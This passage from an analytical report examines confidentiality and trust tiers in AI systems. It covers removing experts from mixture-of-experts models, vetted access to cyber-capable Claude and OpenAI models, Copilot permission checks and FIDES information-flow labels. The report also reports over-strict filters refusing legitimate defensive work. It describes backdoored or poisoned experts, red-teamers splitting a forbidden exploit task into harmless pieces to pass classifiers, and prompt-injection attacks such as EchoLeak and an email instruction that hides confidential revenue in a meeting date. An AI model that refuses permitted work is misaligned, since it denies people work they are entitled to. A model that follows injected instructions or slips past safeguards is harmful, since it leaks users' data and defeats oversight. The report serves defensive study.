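The removal argument assumes that an owner's data affected only its own expert and router row. This is true of the basic method, but less so with router tuning, an optional step that Shi and colleagues also propose. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its documents from public ones, then uses it to select the public documents most similar to its own. After assembling the model, the operator tunes all the router rows together on these selections and on general public text.

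Tuning can leave traces in two ways. First, the owner's private data determined which public documents the operator used, and those documents affected every row. Second, the rows compete with each other. If a cancer clinic's expert handles cancer text well, tuning may lower the scores that other experts give to such text. Those scores stay lower after the clinic withdraws, although tuning without the clinic would not have lowered them.

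The trace is probably faint. With eight experts, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per row, the router has about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. A single patient's record could affect the router only by changing which public documents the classifier selected. Recovering the record from the router's rows would be very hard, though they might still reveal that a cancer clinic had taken part. Shi and colleagues report no test for such traces. The selected documents could reveal more than the rows do, because an operator who receives a list of articles about one rare disease can guess what the clinic treats.

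Tuning therefore makes removal inexact. The operator can make it exact again by keeping the untuned rows and reverting to them when an owner withdraws, or by retuning from those rows without the departing owner's selection. Shi and colleagues used 5 billion tokens for tuning, a tenth of what it takes to train one expert. Skipping tuning lowered scores by 1.1 points in both the four-dataset and the eight-dataset experiments, which seems a small loss if owners have a legal right to withdraw.

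### Experts from malicious owners

FlexOlmo lets owners keep their data private, so nobody else can check it for poison. A malicious owner cannot change the other experts' weights, but its own expert helps produce answers for everyone who uses the model. In a vote among separate models, one bad model can change only one vote, whereas an expert's output is added directly to the sum in every layer where the router picks it.

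The owner also supplies the router row, so it can influence how often the router picks its expert. Suppose the public expert scores 2 for some token and a malicious owner's expert scores 1. If the owner multiplies its row by ten, its expert scores 10 and gets more than 99.9 per cent of the two experts' combined weight. An operator could block this by limiting the norm of each row.

A hidden trigger is harder to catch. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes two earlier attacks on mixture-of-experts models. BadMoE poisons rarely used experts and the router, and BadSwitch uses triggers that direct tokens to sensitive experts. A FlexOlmo owner controls an expert and its router row, which is much of what BadMoE requires.

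Testing each expert before accepting it may not be enough either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in one model and becomes active only after somebody merges that model with others, even harmless ones. The attack targets methods that merge weights, so it may not work on FlexOlmo, which keeps each expert's weights separate. It is still a good reason to test the assembled model, and to retest it whenever an owner joins or leaves.

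Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, put malicious models into four types of system that combine models from different parties. Performance fell by an average of 7.12 per cent on reasoning and 7.94 per cent on safety. External supervisors that disabled suspicious models recovered about 95 per cent of the original performance, but Yang and colleagues consider full resistance to malicious models unsolved.

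FlexOlmo makes this kind of response easy. The operator can run the same tests with and without each expert, much as Reject On Negative Impact does with emails, but without retraining. For seven private experts, this takes eight runs of the tests. These tests would reveal an expert that makes answers worse in general, but not one that does so only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. For high-stakes requests, such as questions about drug doses, the operator could activate only experts from owners it trusts to supply data. It could still activate a less trusted owner's expert for that owner's own staff.

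### Follow-up designs

FlexOlmo can remove an expert cleanly only if everything the experts share stays frozen. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing works poorly for post-training, which changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task with the shared layers frozen, and 46.4 with the layers that take in and produce tokens unfrozen. Their method, BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers, averages the resulting versions, and trains the router on examples from every domain.

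BAR scored 49.1 on average, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything, and its developers can upgrade one expert without retraining the others. But deleting an expert no longer removes its data, because the averaged layers still contain its contribution. To remove that contribution, the operator would have to keep every owner's version of those layers, average them again without that owner's version, and retrain the router. Replacing the public model is even harder, because all the experts need retraining.

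*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory the experts need by subtracting the public expert's weights from each private expert's and compressing the difference into a low-rank correction, like the one in an adapter. A model with seven experts shrank from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Experts needed higher ranks for tests of reasoning than for tests of knowledge, and the maths expert got worse when compressed.

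Pirchert and colleagues downloaded these six experts, which Shi and colleagues had published. If an owner withdrew from FlexOlmo after publication, the operator could delete that owner's expert, but downloaded copies and anything derived from them would remain. An owner who may want to withdraw should therefore give its weights only to an operator who agrees not to pass them on.

Wang and colleagues object to fixed domains such as FlexOlmo's because the labels can be ambiguous and limit what the model learns. In their model, EMO, all tokens in a document share a pool of experts during training, and groups of experts come to specialise in subjects without being given labels. This makes the model easier to shrink, and keeping just a quarter of the experts lowered performance by only about 1 percentage point. However, EMO trains all its experts together, so one owner's documents can affect any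 of them, and the owner has no way to withdraw their data.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) uses no router. Each expert is a soft prompt, a learned sequence of 256 positions placed before the user's text, and the model itself stays frozen. Dropping the prompt removes the expert exactly, and there are no router rows where tuning could leave a trace. Combined soft prompts scored 67.83, compared with 66.19 for the better of two adapter-merging methods. Each added expert lengthens the input, which increases computation and memory use, and it is not yet clear whether performance keeps improving as the number of experts grows.

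## Separate versions of one model: vetted users and classified networks

Besides dividing a model internally with adapters or experts, an operator can give users at different trust levels different versions of the whole model. AI developers now do this with models that can find and exploit software flaws. They restrict access to a skill rather than to anyone's records, but the problem is close to confidentiality because the skill is in weights that all users share, and only some users are allowed to use it.

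### One set of weights, two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the safeguards use its output and the probe's to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so Fable performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

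The difference between the versions can be large. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these rates overstate what an attacker could do to a real user.

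Because the two versions share weights, Anthropic trains only one model, but the public version contains everything the restricted one does, and only the classifiers keep public users from it. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the classifiers, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions its testers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, such as fixing a flaw and testing the fix, and in four of those sessions they got an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own. Even if so, a filter that judges one conversation at a time will always have trouble with a task spread over several.

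### Who gets the less restricted version

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access to Mythos for security work. Penetration testing, in the second row, means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
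| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, handles both for Anthropic. An organisation must supply its registration details and attest to its security controls. If it is applying for Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence that it does red-team work. An established testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application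 for Specialized Access.

The approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service, and its clients may see only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Similarly, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, to have their code scanned for flaws without direct access to the model.

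OpenAI has a comparable program called Daybreak. Defenders in its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get the GPT-6 Astra model with the same standard safeguards as the public. Astra refuses fewer requests only for organisations in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply to join. This group was smaller at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

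OpenAI presents Astra as one model with different safeguards, but it does not state that the weights are identical in every tier. Its specialised cyber models do have different weights from its general models. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to add cyber capabilities, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Fine-tuning can add skills that removing a filter would not, and someone who bypasses the public model's filter does not gain access to those skills. However, the developer has to train, test and update another model.

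### What the public version loses

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work. Since the two models have the same weights, the gap of 5.1 points should come mostly from tasks on which the safeguards were triggered. The gap depends heavily on the task. For the next pair of models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3 per cent for Mythos and 74.6 per cent for Fable on a test of scientific computing.

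When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and an average over all users is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for a security team that works on attacks in every session. Programmers using Fable 5.1 should see about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

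Anthropic still blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, reasoning that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect and attackers often don't. The rule is sensible on average but hinders some defenders. For example, a hospital that wants to check the software in an infusion pump probably has only the compiled version.

In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries. That left those researchers with Anthropic's Opus models while the company enrolled the first participants in a separate access program. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

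### Reasons and objections

Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber skills, knowing that its classifiers would block some legitimate work. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol could "also block legitimate defensive work", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The argument for vetting users is that a defender and a thief can send the same request, so a filter that checks only the request must refuse both or help both. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

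Many defenders have found the filters too strict. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models refuse defenders' requests at high rates. Vetting can fix this quickly for those who qualify. A security researcher who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon. However, that researcher applied early and to a simpler program, and Anthropic now says that reviews for Red Team Access take more than two weeks because of demand.

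A faster review does not help people the rules exclude. A self-employed penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access however good her record is, and a new firm without an accreditation or a published finding has to wait a year. Anthropic also weighs the laws an applicant operates under, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant may therefore be rejected for where it is rather than for anything it has done. These criteria measure how easy an organisation is to check, which is only loosely related to how honest it is. A patient criminal group could register a company and hire two certified testers, though this would create records that most criminals would rather avoid.

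### A copy for each classification level

The companies can share weights between tiers because both versions were trained on the same data, which contains no customer's secrets. Governments face a harder case when they want a model to learn from classified documents. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow information to move up to a higher classification but not down, so a developer can copy an ordinary model's weights onto a secret network, where the model can process secret documents in its prompts. The weights do not change if the operator saves nothing from those sessions.

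Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies, and that the model could read files there but did not learn from them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. One change was that these models refuse less often when they handle classified material. A developer can train this behaviour without any secret documents.

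Fine-tuning on secret documents is different, because the weights then become as secret as the most secret document. An official can declassify a report by reading it and blacking out names, but nobody can review billions of weights this way. Testing the model with questions shows only that those particular questions did not bring out a secret. Training an unclassified model on the secret model's answers would also move information from the secret level to the unclassified one, unless someone reviewed each answer first.

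Suppose an agency works at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on secret data and another on both secret and top-secret data, and does not fine-tune the unclassified copy. Each copy needs its own storage and processors on its own network. If the developer releases a new base model every three months, the agency has to move each release to both classified networks, fine-tune it twice and test the results, for a total of eight fine-tuning runs a year. Keeping one frozen base model and training an adapter for each clearance level would reduce the computation per run, but each network would still need its own copy of the base. The agency would need even more copies if some secrets were restricted to named groups, because two analysts with top-secret clearance may not be entitled to the same files.

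In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A separate copy for each classification level would keep secret material off the unclassified network. But a copy could still reveal one department's intelligence to another department that uses it, so the Pentagon would still need some separation within each level.

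Copying weights up to the secret network also carries a risk that secrecy rules don't cover. A base model trained on web text may contain a backdoor, like those created with 250 documents in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and the backdoor would move onto the secret network with the weights. The Biba integrity rules would forbid the move, but applied strictly they would leave the agency with no large language model, because nobody has enough vetted text to train one. Isolation from the internet limits the damage, since a backdoored model has no easy way to send anything out. But the model could still give wrong answers if a document arriving from outside contained the trigger.

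### A robust model for strangers

Papernot proposed giving strangers a model that resists manipulated inputs and trusted users one that is more accurate. His idea assumes that robustness costs accuracy, which researchers have measured most thoroughly on images. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes the model practise on such images. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

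E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the training images. The maximum is over all changes δ that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The trainer approximates the worst δ by repeatedly adjusting the image in the direction that raises the loss. With seven such adjustments per image, each training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

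In the experiments of Madry and colleagues (2017), an ordinary network classified 95.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an adversarially trained one 87.3 per cent. Under attack, the ordinary network was almost always wrong, while the robust one was right 45.8 per cent of the time. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised the accuracy of robust models to about 94 per cent on clean images and 74 per cent under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The best ordinary classifiers are close to 100 per cent on clean images, so robustness still lowers accuracy by roughly 5 or 6 points on this easy dataset. It also requires a great deal of training.

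Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the accurate model is right on 99 per cent of clean images and on none that an attacker has altered, and the robust one is right on 94 and 74 per cent. If a share a of the images comes from attackers, the two models do equally well when

99(1 − a) = 94(1 − a) + 74a,

which gives a share of about 6 per cent. Below that, the accurate model makes fewer mistakes overall, though a safety-critical system may care more about the deliberate ones. If nine-tenths of the images come from trusted users, sending only the rest to the robust model gives 98.5 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 94 per cent if everyone gets the robust model. Papernot's proposal therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy, provided that the trusted users really do send clean images.

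Even honest, trusted users may submit untrusted content. A hospital physician with a trusted account might upload a scan that a patient brought from elsewhere. A vetted defender who asks Mythos to analyse a malicious file is giving the less restricted version an attacker's text, which may contain instructions meant for the model. The operator should therefore choose the version according to whichever is less trusted, the account or the content. However, this rule would send the defender's file to the restricted version, which is no use to her. Her version therefore has to be robust against hidden instructions as well as permissive. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external test of such instructions.

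### When someone steals a trusted account

In the image example, an attacker who steals a trusted account would succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time against the accurate model, compared with 26 per cent against the robust one. A stolen Mythos account would give the thief access to the model that wrote those Firefox exploits. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, and any request that states a malicious purpose. But a thief has no reason to state one, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

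Both companies have therefore tightened the way users log in. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to own a physical security key, and it disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts. A fake login page is of little use against such a key, because the key responds only to the real site. Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date from which even its lowest tier must use phishing-resistant login methods and give up API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to log in. Until then, these keys expire after seven days. Temporary tokens replace them, and according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* these expire within minutes. A thief who copies a token can use it only until it expires, but one who controls the computer that requests the tokens can keep getting new ones.

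The caps on users help because each extra account is another that could be taken over. If each account had a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 25 accounts would have a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 75 would have a 53 per cent chance. Anthropic counts every administrator towards the cap and suspends the whole organisation's access if it exceeds the cap. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, so defenders have to trust one more company with a record of their own weaknesses.

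To use a stolen account on a classified network, a thief needs access to the network as well as the password. But the model there may have learned from thousands of secret documents, and a single account can question it about all of them. A file server would at least check whether the account has permission to read each document.

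## Documents with different readers: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An organisation can keep the file server's check if its model looks documents up when somebody asks a question, instead of being trained on them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works this way. It reads through emails, documents and chats to find information for its user, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*.

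When the hospital's porter asks such an assistant about the surgeon's salary, it turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the passages with the closest vectors, but only from files that the porter may open. The payroll file never reaches the model, so no wording of the question can make the model reveal the salary. If the hospital withdraws a permission, the change applies to the next question, and the model doesn't need retraining.

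This works only if the file permissions are right. *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report that some customers found Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Those files were probably open to more people than anyone intended, which matters little until an assistant searches all of them at once.

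Even if all permissions are set correctly, the permission check covers only the person who asks. Other people may receive the answer, and the prompt may contain text that somebody else wrote.

### Permission for every participant

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that a system should use a document in training, retrieval or generation only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to read it.

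Bhatt and colleagues' main example is an email assistant. Alice asks it to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains an instruction that Alice doesn't notice but the assistant reads. The assistant looks up a project's confidential revenue in Alice's mailbox, which it is allowed to do because Alice has access, and hides the figure in the reply. The revenue is $7 million, so the draft suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it. The same can happen in a shared document. One author plants an instruction, a colleague later asks the assistant to improve the text, and the assistant adds something from the colleague's private files that the first author can then read. Bhatt and colleagues describe these attacks step by step but don't measure how often they succeed.

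Filters have trouble detecting this attack. Alice's manager might send the same request for a good reason, so a filter on incoming mail cannot identify the attack from the request alone. A filter on the draft would have to recognise a date as a revenue figure. The attack differs from legitimate work in who receives the answer, which a system can look up.

If Alice replies to Bob and copies in Charlie, the assistant may therefore use only what all three can read. For a shared document, it has to check that everyone with access to the document can also read the material it uses. If any reader lacks access to a passage, the assistant asks Alice for consent to include it, or leaves it out if it sends mail without her review.

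This stops the leak however Bob words his instruction, because the revenue figure never reaches the model unless Alice agrees. It doesn't stop contamination, since Bob could still make the assistant write a misleading reply. The rule is also stricter than ordinary office practice, where people often tell customers things from files the customers cannot open. Because people outside the organisation can open hardly any of its files, the assistant would have to draft replies to them from the email thread alone or keep asking for consent. A user who is asked all day will probably start approving the requests without reading them.

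### How much data remains usable

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 documents and three staff members. The physician can read 700, the pharmacist 600 and the billing clerk 300, and their permissions overlap as follows.

| Who can read the document | Documents |
|---|---|
| All three | 100 |
| Physician and pharmacist only | 300 |
| Physician and clerk only | 50 |
| Pharmacist and clerk only | 50 |
| Physician only | 250 |
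| Pharmacist only | 150 |
| Clerk only | 100 |

The assistant can use a document only if every participant can read it.

| Participants | Usable documents | Participants × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 700 | 700 |
| Pharmacist | 600 | 600 |
| Clerk | 300 | 300 |
| Physician and pharmacist | 400 | 800 |
| Physician and clerk | 150 | 300 |
| Pharmacist and clerk | 150 | 300 |
| All three | 100 | 300 |

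When the physician writes to the pharmacist, 400 documents remain, which is probably enough for a question about a prescription. Copying in the clerk reduces this to 100, and copying in a patient who cannot open any of them reduces it to none. With retrieval, this restriction applies only to that email, and the physician can ask again alone and use all 700 documents.

### Choosing documents for Copilot Tuning

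Fine-tuning is less flexible, because only users who can read every training document may use the resulting model. A model for all three members of staff could be trained on only 100 of the 1,000 documents, and nobody would be allowed to use a model trained on all of them.

If an administrator names the users, the system selects every document they can all read. Otherwise it must choose users and documents together. Bhatt and colleagues treat the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users or groups on the other, and a line wherever a user may read a document. They look for a biclique, which is a set of users and documents where every user has a line to every document. The best biclique has the most lines, counted as the number of users multiplied by the number of documents. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

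Their shortcut starts from each access list that occurs in the organisation. It collects all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds any other users who can also read all of those documents. It keeps the result with the highest product of users and documents. In the hospital, this is 800, for a model fine-tuned on 400 documents and shared by the physician and the pharmacist. The clerk gets no fine-tuned model, whereas separate adapters for each domain could have served the clerk too.

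The shortcut can miss the best answer. If Ann, Ben and Cy can read one document, and Ann, Ben and Di can read another, the best choice is to train on both documents for Ann and Ben, which gives 4 (two users times two documents). Starting from either access list gives only 3 (three users times one document). The problem should be smaller when a few access lists cover most of the documents, which Bhatt and colleagues consider common in large organisations.

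Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own data. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how much data customers could use or how well the models performed. They also leave changes in permissions to future work. If the hospital restricted one of the 400 documents to physicians, the pharmacist would have to lose access to the whole model until someone retrained it without that document. When a participant comes from outside the organisation, the system uses a general model that wasn't fine-tuned on private data.

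### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production language model system. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, and zero-click means the victim does not have to open or click anything.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack began with an email from outside the organisation. Copilot put the email in the same prompt as the user's private content, followed the email's instructions, retrieved other data and included it in a request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported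 no known use of it against customers, so the evidence comes from a controlled demonstration by researchers.

Such an attack can succeed even when the permission check works perfectly, because the user is allowed to read everything that Copilot retrieves. A stranger's text can direct a search that runs with the user's permissions, and the results can then leave the system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that an attacker could also exploit by email, but only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but the fix blocked only one way of getting data out and left the underlying problem in place.

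A similar flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a Gmail account. The data left from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Checking the visible recipients would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the user was not writing to the attacker. To prevent it, the rule would have to count the author of every text in the prompt as a participant. But then Copilot could never compare a supplier's offer with the hospital's internal budget, which is the kind of task people want an assistant for.

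### Emails labelled confidential

Organisations can also stop Copilot from using certain material, even when the user is allowed to read it. This control failed in early 2026, when an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. The problem came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft began to deploy a fix in early February. TechRadar reported in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* that inboxes were unaffected, but presumed that sent threads would include some incoming mail.

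The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the result as privacy breaches. Microsoft disagrees. It told Windows Report, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that its access controls remained intact and nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but it acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

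Microsoft's account is plausible, because people can read their own drafts and sent mail. But an organisation may also keep an email away from Copilot because anything in a prompt can end up in an answer that the user passes on, and the bug removed that protection. The bug also shows why MITRE wanted a reference monitor to check every access. The emails were labelled correctly and the organisation had the right rule, but the software did not apply the rule in two folders.

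### Dividing the search index

Permission checks also slow down the search. An assistant cannot compare a question with millions of passage vectors one at a time, so it uses an index that finds most of the nearest ones quickly. The usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the truly nearest permitted passages that the search finds.

The operator can build a separate index for each group of users. A search then needs no permission filter, but the operator has to store a copy of each document in the index of every group that can read it. With one shared index, the operator stores each document once, and the system filters by permission before, during or after the search.

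Filtering after the search is simple but wasteful. If a user can read 4 per cent of the documents, and permissions are unrelated to the question's subject, the search has to fetch about 250 passages to get 10 permitted ones. Filtering before the search means listing all the permitted passages and comparing the question with each of them. This doesn't miss any relevant permitted passage, but it is slow when the list has tens of thousands of entries.

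Many indexes link each vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. If the search filters out forbidden vectors as it goes, it may find no path between the permitted ones. Jin, Maggs and colleagues (2026) note in *Curator* that if a user can read a share s of the vectors, the index needs about m/s links per vector to give each one m permitted neighbours. For 16 neighbours and a share of 4 per cent, that is 400 links, which takes a lot of memory.

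An earlier paper on the same system, *Curator* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that separate indexes were on average 37.2 times faster than filtering during the search but used 10.1 times as much memory. The paper's own index stores every vector once in a shared tree of clusters and gives each customer a pruned version of the tree, with fine branches where the customer has many documents and coarse ones elsewhere.

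This was 7.7 times faster than the better of two filtered indexes on a million photographs, and 40.3 times faster on two million research abstracts, with recall of at least 95 per cent. It needed little more memory than the filtered indexes. The fastest separate indexes were still 3.3 to 4.7 times faster than this. The 2026 version is a second index used only when a filter matches few documents. It made such searches up to 20.9 times faster than listing the permitted passages first, and increased memory use by 4.3 per cent.

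In the 2024 tests, each simulated customer could see all the photographs with a certain tag or all the papers in certain fields. Permissions therefore followed subject matter, which should suit a tree of clusters. Permissions in a real company may follow subject matter less closely.

*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It bases its partitions on roles such as "finance" or "engineering", because organisations have far fewer roles than users. It starts with one shared index and splits off partitions where they save the most search time for the memory they use. Partitions can overlap, and the system still filters results by permission after each search.

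Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 roles searching a million Wikipedia passages. The table shows how much storage complete separation would need, compared with one shared index.

| Simulated permissions | Documents an average user can read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
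| Job functions, up to three roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Job functions, up to nine roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

For the hierarchy, HoneyBee answered queries 6 times faster than a shared index that filtered results after the search, and used 1.4 times the storage. Both had a recall of 0.95. In a test that returned 100 passages instead of 10, HoneyBee was 13.5 times faster and used 1.24 times the memory, mainly because the filtered search had to consider more than 3,000 candidates. With random roles, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage. The partitions help when people in the same department read the same files, but they help little when permissions have no pattern or when users can read a large share of the files.

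A shared index also protects documents only if every search applies the filter. If a programmer forgets it in one place, as apparently happened with the two email folders, a search can return anyone's documents. With a separate index for each group, the same mistake exposes only documents that the group may read. An operator might therefore keep a few very sensitive collections, such as psychiatric notes, in their own indexes regardless of the effect on speed. Yalamarthi and Pappachan add that modern vector databases do not fully support fine-grained permissions.

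The participant rule makes these searches harder. In the hospital example, the physician can read 70 per cent of the documents, so filtering after a search for the physician alone requires about 14 candidates to yield 10 results. Filtering for all three participants requires about 100. Building an index for every possible list of recipients would be infeasible, so the system would have to filter.

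### Labels that follow the data

An index can check a document when the assistant retrieves it, but an assistant that can send messages or make payments may use the document many steps later. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps a label on data throughout a task. The label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the assistant combines two items, x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

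readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The result counts as trusted only if both items are. Ordinary software outside the model checks the labels before each action. It blocks a message if any recipient is missing from the list of readers, and it blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision. These checks would catch the reply that hid a revenue figure in a date, because the draft carries the revenue document's label even though the figure is disguised.

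Spreading labels are a problem in FIDES, as they are under MITRE's low-water mark. FIDES cannot identify which parts of a prompt affected the model's output, so the output and everything the model writes later in the conversation take on the labels of the whole prompt. If each of ten documents is open to a random 80 of 100 employees, only about 11 people on average may receive a summary of all ten. Real permissions overlap more than that, but integrity labels spread faster than permission labels. After the assistant reads one outside email, the whole conversation is untrusted, and the assistant can no longer add a meeting to the calendar.

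FIDES limits this by keeping such data away from the main model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the task requires a summary, a second model without access to tools reads the emails and puts the summary in another variable.

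Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an email says. FIDES can then restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether the email asks for a meeting. The operator may decide that one bit from an untrusted source is safe enough to act on. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting into the calendar, but could not use one bit to tell the assistant to send out the payroll file.

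Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from a separate test, the number of attacks that succeeded after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average (calculated) | Successful attacks |
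|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without variables. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic assistant with the same checks. But it was about 34 points lower than that of the basic assistant without checks, which is the drop a company would notice when it turned FIDES on.

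Part of this loss should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused variable names or called tools it did not need, and with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic assistant grew to 16 points. Other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In banking and Slack, more than 40 per cent of tasks require the model to see data before it can choose its next step. Restricting the second model to yes-or-no answers might let the assistant complete some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues did not include that feature in the test.

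Labelling was also easy in the experiment, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from, so it would have to label whole sources as untrusted, and probably more of them than necessary.

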